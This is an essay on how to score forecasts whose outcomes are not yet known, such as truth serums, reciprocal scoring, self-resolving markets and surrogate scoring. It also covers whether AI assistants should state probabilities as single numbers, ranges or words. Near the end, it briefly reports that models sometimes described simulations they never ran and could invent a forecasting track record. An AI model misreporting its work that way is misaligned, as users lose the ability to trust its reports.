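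Making a forecaster more consistent may not make it more accurate, even if inconsistent forecasters tend to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini related questions and replaced its answers with the consistent probabilities that a trader exploiting the inconsistencies would have moved them to. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used in the correction, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. This makes sense, because the correction adds no information about the world. If a model gives 90% to a win and 30% to a loss, the method changes these to about 82% and 18%, which are still far off if the polls support only a 40% chance of winning.

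A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right, although failing a check shows that something is wrong.

### Putting other forecasters in place of the outcome

Another approach is to score a forecast against other people's answers. The simplest version rewards people for giving the same answer, but this discourages them from using knowledge the others lack. Lehmann describes a game in which two players earn points by giving a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

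The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a cleverer score in 2004, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

ln(share of people who gave the answer / geometric mean of the shares people predicted).

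Suppose we ask many forecasters whether the chance that colds will halve is above 10%, and also ask them to predict what percentage of forecasters will give each answer. If 40% say yes and the typical prediction was 25%, "yes" scores ln(40/25) = 0.47. If the typical prediction for "no" was 75%, "no" scores ln(60/75) = −0.22. An answer gets a positive score when it is more common than forecasters predicted.

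This should encourage honesty, the argument goes, because people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who thinks the chance is above 10% will usually predict more "yes" answers than someone who disagrees. The first person should therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common "yes" is, which makes "yes" their best answer.

The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule, that the group is large, and that the others answer honestly. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, so they tested the method. In their first experiment, 133 people said which names and terms they recognized from a list of 72, a third of which were invented. People who stood to earn money from their truth-serum scores claimed to recognize fewer invented items, even when the researchers also offered ten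 cents for every item they claimed to know.

Lehmann reasonably objects that in most such tests, the researchers told people that honesty would earn the highest score and didn't explain the formula, so the results may show only that people believed the researchers. Weaver and Prelec have some evidence against this from an experiment in which people saw their running scores without any explanation and still became more honest over time. But the method at best reveals what people sincerely think, and if most forecasters overestimate medical progress, their honest answers will be wrong.

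#### Two teams that predict each other

Karger and colleagues' *reciprocal scoring* divides experienced forecasters into two teams and rewards each forecaster for being close to the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully should do the same, because careful research is the best way to predict that team's median.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could also all put in little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling. Each outcome is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Only 500 million remains stable if everyone knows that at least one of them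 always does the serious modeling, and all expect that modeling to lead to the same figure.

Private information causes a similar problem. Someone who has read an important article in a rarely spoken language may ignore it, because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. This seems somewhat optimistic, because the person who finds it also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

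A test of reciprocal scoring used ten questions that would settle within a month, on subjects such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The test randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on Brier-style accuracy (ordinary scoring), another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third was eligible for prizes drawn at random. On the main measure, the reciprocal-scoring group was about as accurate as the ordinary-scoring group (p = 0.40), and both beat the random-prize group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (p = 0.03).

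As Lehmann points out, this experiment differs slightly from the method that Karger and colleagues propose. The participants predicted the estimates of superforecasters rather than those of a second team like their own. The superforecasters' prizes depended on the real outcomes, and the participants may have assumed that such experts would be close to the truth. The experiment therefore shows that a respected panel can motivate people to work carefully. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies or bundles of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly close, but we can't tell how accurate those medians were because nobody can observe the true effects.

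#### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let forecasters take turns. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds any private information and states a new probability. After each turn, the market closes with a fixed probability, and the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. If the last forecast is r, anyone earlier who changed the probability from q₀ to q receives

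r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose a forecaster raises the market's estimate of the chance that colds will halve from 5% to 10%. If the market closes at 12%, the forecaster receives 0.12 × 0.693 − 0.88 × 0.054 = 0.036. If it closes at 5%, the forecaster loses 0.017. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so under the right conditions the closing estimate is the best available.

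Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning it is each forecaster's best policy if the others are honest too. The proof relies on the demanding assumptions that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs, and have pieces of evidence that are independent of one another once we fix whether the event happens. The researchers also show that forecasters earn nothing if they all agree to ignore their evidence.

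#### Correcting an unreliable report

Sometimes there is a report of the outcome, but it is unreliable. Many hospitals may not publish their outages, for example, though local news might cover them. Suppose the news misses 20% of major outages and wrongly reports one at 10% of the hospitals that had none. *Surrogate scoring* corrects a forecaster's score for these errors. Let e₁ be the chance that the report misses a real event, e₀ the chance that it reports an event that didn't happen, and S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) the Brier scores that a forecast of p would get if the event happened or didn't. The corrected scores are:

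- if the report says yes, [(1 − e₀)S(p, 1) − e₁S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)
- if the report says no, [(1 − e₁)S(p, 0) − e₀S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

A 30% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.49 after an outage and 0.09 without one. If the news is used in place of the outcome, the forecast gets 0.604 when the news reports an outage and 0.033 when it doesn't. When a hospital has an outage, the news reports it 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × 0.604 + 0.2 × 0.033 = 0.49. When there is no outage, the same calculation gives 0.09. On average, the forecaster gets the score that the true outcome would have given.

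Liu and Chen (2018) prove in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* that this holds for any proper scoring rule. But individual scores become noisier as the report gets worse. In this example, the two possible scores are 0.57 apart. If both error rates were 45%, they would be 4 apart, and we would need many more hospitals to average out the noise. If the error rates add up to 100%, the report gives no information about whether there was an outage, and the method fails.

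Someone also has to know the error rates. Liu and Chen propose using other forecasters' answers as the report and estimating the error rates from how often one, two or three randomly chosen forecasters say yes to the same question. This requires many questions and forecasters whose errors are independent. The organizer must also know whether most of the true answers are yes or no, because otherwise a group that is usually right would look the same as one that is usually wrong. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a simpler related method called proxy scoring, which takes the crowd's average forecast, moves it away from 50%, and treats the result as the true probability.

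Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods of scoring people against each other and doesn't yet recommend using any of them in science, policy or business, because the evidence is sparse and weak. In a 2025 study of low-probability events, proxy scoring improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did, which is encouraging for the hospital manager. But in one online experiment, players who repeatedly earned money for matching reports soon learned to coordinate on false ones, while people who received a flat fee were more honest.

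### When the other forecasters are copies of one model

Those players had to learn to coordinate, but copies of one AI model will tend to agree from the start because they share the same training and often find the same sources. This agreement undermines each of the four methods in a different way.

The Bayesian truth serum gives higher scores to answers that are more common than predicted. If 100 copies of a model answer a question and each correctly predicts how the others will answer, every answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores ln 1 = 0, whether it is true or false. If the copies predict one another badly, their scores will vary, but the variation will reflect how well the model predicts its own answers.

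Reciprocal scoring would give nearly perfect scores to two teams of copies of the same model. If the model's forecast is 30% where the evidence supports 7%, both teams' medians will be near 30%. A copy that found better evidence and moved to 7% would lose points.

In a self-resolving market, the copies may count the same evidence repeatedly, as the voter would if she heard one assistant's answer from five friends and treated their reports as independent. Three copies that had all read the same poll could move an election market from 50% to 70%, then 84%, then 93%. Each would earn money if a fourth copy moved the market higher. If the copies account for sharing the same evidence, the market stays at 70% and gives no more information than asking the model once.

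Surrogate scoring is most misleading in this case if the error rates are estimated from the forecasters' own answers. Suppose the copies always agree, saying yes to 30% of the questions and no to the rest. The only informative solution to Liu and Chen's equations then has both error rates at zero, so the copies' answers would be used as the truth.

Models from different companies are better judges of each other, but they may still rely on the same sources, as Wheeler's ten chatbots did. Reciprocal scoring would reward FutureSearch and Preseen for agreeing about colds even if the same articles had misled both. One precaution is to check whether two systems tend to get the same resolved questions wrong. If they do, their agreement about 2040 should count for little.

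*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide platform for long-range forecasts by people and AI. For questions that can't be resolved yet, the platform would use scores of this kind, but label them provisional and keep them separate from scores based on facts. This seems like the right policy, especially if many of the forecasters run on the same few models.

### Does the forecast move too much?

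A forecast about 2040 can change many times before then, and the changes can reveal a fault. If a forecaster expects next month's probability to be higher than today's, it should raise today's. So a forecaster that uses its evidence properly expects next month's probability, p′, to equal today's, p, on average. It follows that

expected value of (p′ − p)² = p(1 − p) − expected value of p′(1 − p′).

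The left side of the equation measures how much the forecast moves, and the right side measures how much uncertainty disappears. Uncertainty here is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin based a test on this equation in 2021. Over many questions, the average movement should match the average fall in uncertainty, and we can compare the two at any date without waiting for an outcome.

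For a forecast that starts at 7%, the total movement (the sum of squared changes) we should expect by the time the question settles is 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.065. Suppose a system alternates between 7% and 15% each month. After ten changes it is back at 7%, as uncertain as it was at the start, but its total movement is 10 × 0.08² = 0.064, nearly all we should expect before 2040. On one question, mixed news could cause this. If it happens on hundreds of questions, the system is probably overreacting to news or giving unsteady answers.

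AI systems can fail this test because their answers vary between runs, even when nothing in the world has changed. In Murphy's example, five runs of one system on the same question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Two independent runs with that spread would have an expected squared difference of 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The total allowance for a question that starts at 50% is 0.25, so asking three more times could use up almost all of it. A tester should therefore average many runs on each date before measuring movement.

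A system that gave 7% every month until 2039 would pass the test, because its forecast wouldn't move and its uncertainty wouldn't fall. The test can detect unsteady forecasts and predictable drift, but not whether 7% was a sensible starting point.

### Settling part of the question early

If outcomes can be measured but checking them all is too expensive, organizers can check a random sample. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that collected forecasts of whether findings from about 3,000 social science papers would hold up in a new study, but could fund only about 250 new studies. In one design, the organizers select each finding with a known probability and divide its payoff by that probability, so a finding with a 5% chance of being checked pays 20 times as much if it is selected. Forecasters then have the same expected reward as if every finding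 were checked, which gives them a reason to forecast each one carefully.

This could work for health forecasts too. An organizer could collect forecasts about 100 mild illnesses and pay for a proper national survey of five, chosen at random. Forecasters must not be able to influence the choice. If the organizer preferred to survey illnesses with low forecasts, for example, a forecaster could manipulate the forecasts so that the survey covered the illnesses they would profit from.

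When a question resolves far in the future, we can score a forecast of an earlier event that bears on the answer. Suppose an assistant gives a 20% chance that a broad preventive treatment for colds succeeds in a large trial by 2033. It gives a 31% chance that colds halve by 2040 if the treatment succeeds, and 1% otherwise. Its overall chance that colds halve is then 0.2 × 31% + 0.8 × 1% = 7%. In 2033 we could score the 20% and check that the assistant moves to about 31% or 1% unless it has learned something else. But we still couldn't score the 31%, which depends on whether people would use a daily spray to avoid a mild illness.

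The usefulness of early events depends on how closely they are connected to the final one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) calls good stand-ins for long-run outcomes "elusive" in the case of threats to humanity. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered a chance to see whether forecasters who were more accurate on early questions at least tended to give higher or lower estimates of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that settled first.

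Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

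Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The more accurate forecasters didn't lean towards high or low estimates, so their record gives us no reason to favor either side. We can't conclude that short-run skill is useless for forecasting extinction, because nobody knows which long-term estimates are right. A clearer pattern could still emerge, since there were only 38 questions and the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was small. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

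The early results on AI are more informative. Across three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved, and experts gave 24.6%. For the Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

If someone in 2022 had given the Olympiad result a 50% chance, that forecast would have had an error of 0.23, measured as the squared gap from the superforecasters' 2.3%. Anyone who copied the superforecasters would have had an error of zero, and could also have passed the consistency check by giving the opposite result 97.7%. Once the medal result was known, the 50% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and the 2.3% forecast a score of 0.95.

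## Should the AI give one number, a range or no number?

If a coin has landed heads in half of several thousand tosses, an assistant should give a 50% chance of heads on the next one. It might also give 50% for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, because it doesn't know which side the bend favors. The two answers are the same, although the assistant knows far more about the first coin. A 50% election forecast could likewise be based on thirty good polls or on no evidence.

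Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from what he called the *weight* of the evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight, because we know more than before. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) traces the idea into his economics, where he warned against relying on matters that are "very uncertain" and explained in a footnote that he didn't mean "very improbable".

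### How far would the number move?

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed *resilience*, a related idea that is easier to measure, in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* (1977). A probability is resilient if new evidence would change it very little.

Suppose the hospital manager wants to know whether a planned software update will overrun into the working day. One supplier has carried out 200 such updates, of which 100 overran. Another has never carried one out. The version of Laplace's rule that allows for failures puts the chance of an overrun at (100 + 1) / (200 + 2) for the first supplier and (0 + 1) / (0 + 2) for the second, which is 50% for both. Then the manager hears that each supplier's next two updates, at other hospitals, overran. The first supplier's figure rises to 103/204, or 50.5%, and the second's to 3/4, or 75%.

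The difference affects what the manager should do. The EA Forum's *Credal resilience* explains that new information is usually worth more when a probability is less resilient. Say an overrun would cost $100,000, and extra staff who could prevent it would cost $40,000. At 50%, the manager should hire the staff with either supplier. But suppose the manager could first wait for the results of two more updates. With the experienced supplier, no result would change the decision, so waiting is worth nothing. With the new supplier, the chance that neither update overruns is one in three. The risk would then fall to 25%, and the manager would save $15,000 on average by not hiring the staff, so waiting is worth about $5,000.

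A probability's resilience depends on the kind of news. For the well-tested coin, the probability of heads stays near 50% through any ordinary run of tosses, but goes to 0% or 100% as soon as someone sees how the toss in question landed. An election forecast also goes to 0% or 100% once the result is known. An assistant that calls its 70% "stable" should therefore say what kind of news would barely change it, such as one more poll.

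### The case for a range

Some philosophers and statisticians think that we should use a range of probabilities when the evidence is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents a famous example by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities can explain both choices if these people want the best chance of winning, because the first choice requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires it to be less probable.

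A range can explain both choices. Red's probability is exactly 1/3, while blue's could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and people avoid the two bets with unknown chances. According to the encyclopedia, this pattern may be rarer than researchers used to think. People may also avoid these bets because they suspect that the person offering them knows something they don't.

Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce defend ranges as a rational response to evidence. Levi argued that sometimes any exact number would be arbitrary, even after careful thought. Walley treated a range as a pair of prices. Someone who gives a candidate a 10% to 80% chance of winning would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins, sell one for 80 cents or more, and decline to trade in between. Joyce holds that we should give heads a probability of exactly 50% for a coin that tests have shown to be fair,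 but the whole range from 0% to 100% for a coin of unknown bias.

Sometimes a range follows from arithmetic. If the voter's candidate has a 70% chance of winning and her party has a 60% chance of taking the Senate, the chance of both is between 30% and 60%. Narrowing that range requires knowing how the two outcomes are connected.

The width of a range is still a poor measure of how much evidence there is. If one reliable witness says a coin favors heads and another says it favors tails, we have more evidence than before but no reason for a narrower range. A range that starts at 0% to 100% may also never shrink. If it includes every possible prior, some will be so strong that a thousand years without an outage would hardly change them.

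In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) build ranges into a language model by training several variants of it and recording the lowest and highest probability that any variant gives each answer. The system commits to an answer only if its lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. On multiple-choice questions, it committed 73% to 91% of the time and was right in 89% to 98% of those cases. It committed less often when the researchers corrupted the background text. These results concern confidence in answers, so they don't show that such ranges would help with predicting elections.

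### Two bets that nobody should refuse

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, begins with a case in which a range looks attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is it that the next object is toothpaste? No statistics help, and "10% to 80%" seems more sensible than "54%". Elga then imagines offering someone with that range two bets on the same claim, one right after the other:

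| Bet | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Worth accepting at a single probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | lose $10 | win $15 | below 60% |
| B | win $15 | lose $10 | above 40% |

Anyone who accepts both bets gains $5 whatever happens, so it is foolish to refuse both. A person with a single probability will always accept at least one, because one bet is worth taking at any probability below 60% and the other at any probability above 40%. But the range from 10% to 80% includes numbers on both sides of each threshold. If that makes each bet optional, a person with this range may refuse both and turn down a sure $5, even if they know that both bets are coming and care only about money.

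Elga considers several solutions. People could bet according to the midpoint of their range, 45%, but then a single number determines how they bet and the range has no purpose. Someone who refuses bet A could narrow their range to 60–80%, which would make them accept bet B. Elga objects that refusing a bet isn't evidence about the event, just as putting on a rain poncho isn't evidence that it will rain. They could instead plan to accept B if they refuse A. But B offers the same gains and losses whether or not they were offered A, so Elga sees no reason why someone who cares only about money should have to accept it in one case and not the other.

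Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, which is hard to believe when taking both guarantees $5. A better reply is that people with ranges don't have to refuse both. Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga values the first bet without taking the second into account. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend choosing the option with the highest minimum expected gain across the range.

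Suppose someone with the 10–80% range follows this rule and thinks ahead. If they accept A, they would also accept B, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone has an expected loss of $5 at the 80% end. If they refuse A, they would also refuse B and gain nothing, because B alone has an expected loss of $7.50 at the 10% end. Since $5 is better than nothing, they accept A and then B.

This answers Elga's example, but the rule is very cautious. The same person would refuse to pay 11 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, even though the ticket is worth more than that at nearly every probability in their range.

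Elga's argument also has limited consequences for what an assistant should tell people. It concerns what a perfectly rational agent believes, and he allows that two such agents might hold different exact numbers on the same evidence. Even if he is right, a user has no reason to care about the difference between 54% and 55%.

### One number, with the evidence stated separately

Scott Alexander has a simpler defense of single numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He gives 50% for a fair coin, for a coin with an unknown bias, and for an unnamed process whose outcomes are arbitrarily labeled "heads" and "tails". He argues that the number describes the balance between the outcomes, not how much we know. We can also answer "no" both when asked whether vaccines cause autism and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, though dozens of excellent studies support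 the first answer and nobody has ever proposed that monkey blood causes autism. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

He seems right about what the number means. But many users won't think to ask, and an assistant can easily add a sentence about its evidence.

The economist Frank Knight thought that some uncertainty should not have a number. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for chances that people can calculate or measure from many similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others, which he thought included most business decisions. He knew that businesspeople form estimates in such situations and judge how reliable those estimates are, but he denied that these judgments were measurements.

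By Knight's standard, the outage rate across 1,000 hospital-years is a measured risk, but the chance of an AI treaty enforced by cryptographic checks is not. This is a good reason for an assistant to say which of its figures come from counting cases, but a weaker reason to withhold the others, because people deciding whether to donate to a campaign for the treaty need some idea of its chances.

If an assistant gives a range, there should be a way to show that the range was wrong. A range of 0% to 100% can never be wrong, but it is useless. An assistant could instead give a range for how its own forecast would change with more research: "4%, and there's an even chance that another day of research would leave me between 3% and 6%." A developer could run the extra research on a few hundred questions and check whether about half of the new figures fall inside the stated ranges. This test doesn't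 require knowing the outcomes, so it also works for questions about 2040. It measures how well the assistant predicts changes in its forecasts, but not whether the forecasts are accurate.

### What readers make of ranges and words

Giving a range doesn't seem to reduce trust in a speaker much. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, about figures such as the unemployment rate. Adding a numerical range reduced people's trust only slightly, while saying in words that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced it more. Those ranges described quantities that already had a true value, so people might react differently to a range around the chance of a future event.

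Giving two percentages in one sentence is riskier. In 2016, Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen studied statements such as "There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain." They found that the choice between "there is a probability" and "I am certain" affected how people understood a statement and judged the speaker. An assistant that used both phrases would need to explain what it is 70% certain of, because a 60% forecast isn't simply right or wrong.

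The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) avoids this problem by using numbers for only one of its two scales. Its likelihood scale defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how consistent it is. An assistant could use both scales by saying "50%, low confidence" about the untested coin and "50%, very high confidence" about the tested one. Users would need to know that "low confidence" describes the evidence and doesn't make heads less likely.

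Giving a probability only in words loses a lot of information. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what percentage each of 11 expressions of probability means. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but generally gave them higher percentages. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. So if a model calls side effects "unlikely", a patient may imagine a lower risk than the model would assign to that word.

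The researchers also gave each model a percentage, asked for a word or phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what percentage that phrase means. The answers were off by the following amounts on average:

| Model | Average error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |

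A model that always answered 50%, whatever the phrase, would be off by about 25 points. Even the best model's average error is larger than the 3% risk the manager asked about, although errors may be smaller near zero. The models were given the words without context. An earlier study that Petridis and colleagues cite found that models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they treated the statement it described as true.

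### What the developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, admit what it doesn't know, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This guidance mixes three readings of probability. Calibration concerns the model's track record, "evidence" suggests the logical reading, and the confidence Claude has is its degree of belief.

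An accurate report of Claude's confidence can differ from a well-calibrated forecast. Suppose Claude is 70% confident that a candidate will win, but only 60% of the election forecasts it previously made at 70% confidence came true. Saying 70% would accurately report its confidence, but 60% would be better calibrated. Ideally, learning about its record would lower its confidence to 60%, but the constitution doesn't explain what Claude should say if that doesn't happen.

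In Claude's constitution, Anthropic considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. It leaves room for tact, since someone facing a difficult diagnosis, for example, may not want to hear how likely a treatment is to work. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose its answer as a policy for all of them. That is a good way to think about forecasts, because many people will ask about the same election and most won't ask a follow-up question.

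In its *Model Spec* (2025), the rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI prefers everyday language for uncertainty and generally reserves percentages for users who ask for them. OpenAI aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible, and *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the "Express uncertainty" rule as only a guideline, a default that users can override. OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

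This ranking works well for a question about the capital of Australia, but it is hard to apply to an election. If the assistant says 70% and the candidate loses, its answer wasn't simply wrong, so we can't use the ranking to decide whether it should have said 70%, said 60% or declined to answer. Neither company's document explains what the probability of an event should mean.

### One full answer

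The manager asked about the chance of a major outage next year. Suppose the assistant has found the regulator's records and knows that the hospital has outdated software and regularly tests a backup system. A full answer could be:

> I'd put the chance of a major outage in 2027 at about 4%. I'm using the regulator's definition, which is that staff across the hospital can't open patient records for at least four hours. This is my judgment, starting from the regulator's records of 1,000 hospital-years. The yearly rate was 3% overall, 6% at hospitals with your software and 2% at hospitals that test a backup. Only 15 hospital-years had both features, so I combined the two effects. Other reasonable ways to use these records give 2% to 7%. Nobody has scored my forecasts of hospital outages. If your latest backup test failed, I'd raise the figure to about 11%.

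The 4% is the earlier estimate that combines the effects of the old software and the backup tests. The lower end of the range is the rate for hospitals that test a backup, and the upper end is the rate for the small group with both features, which had one outage in 15 hospital-years. The 11% comes from assuming, as before, that a failed test triples the odds of an outage, here from 4:96 to 12:96.

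The first sentence gives the event, the date and the number, so a manager in a hurry can stop reading there. The phrase "my own judgment" matters because the 4% isn't the observed rate for any group of hospitals. If the figure had come from a prediction market, the assistant should have named the market and given the time of the price.

The statement about the assistant's record is the hardest to get right, because a model usually can't look up how its past forecasts turned out. Its developer would have to test it and give it the results. Without them, the assistant should say it has no record to report. Filbry and colleagues found that models sometimes described simulations they had never run, and a model could similarly invent a track record.

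Whether the manager needs more than "about 4%" depends on the decision. Suppose a spare system costs $50,000 a year and would prevent any outage, and an outage would cost the hospital $1 million. The spare system is worth buying if the risk is above 5%. At 4% it isn't, but the range of 2% to 7% includes risks above 5%, so the manager should check the latest backup test first. If the spare system cost only $10,000 a year, it would be worth buying at any risk in that range, and "about 4%" would have been enough.

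Long answers have drawbacks. The manager's answer contains six different percentages, and a hurried reader might remember the 6% or the 11% instead of the 4%. Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For the voter, a short answer is usually better: "She has about a 70% chance of winning, going by this morning's price on Kalshi." The voter can ask for more if she needs it.

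Refusing to answer has drawbacks too, because the manager still has to decide whether to buy the $50,000 system. Not buying it makes financial sense only if the risk is below 5%, and without the assistant's figure, the manager has to guess whether it is.

Giving no number is easier to justify when the figure would depend almost entirely on an arbitrary choice. For a new type of records system with no history, Laplace's rule gave a 50% chance of an outage in the first year when we counted in years, and 92% when we counted in months. An assistant that picked either figure would mislead the manager. The assistant should say that it has no basis for a number yet and look for records of similar systems.
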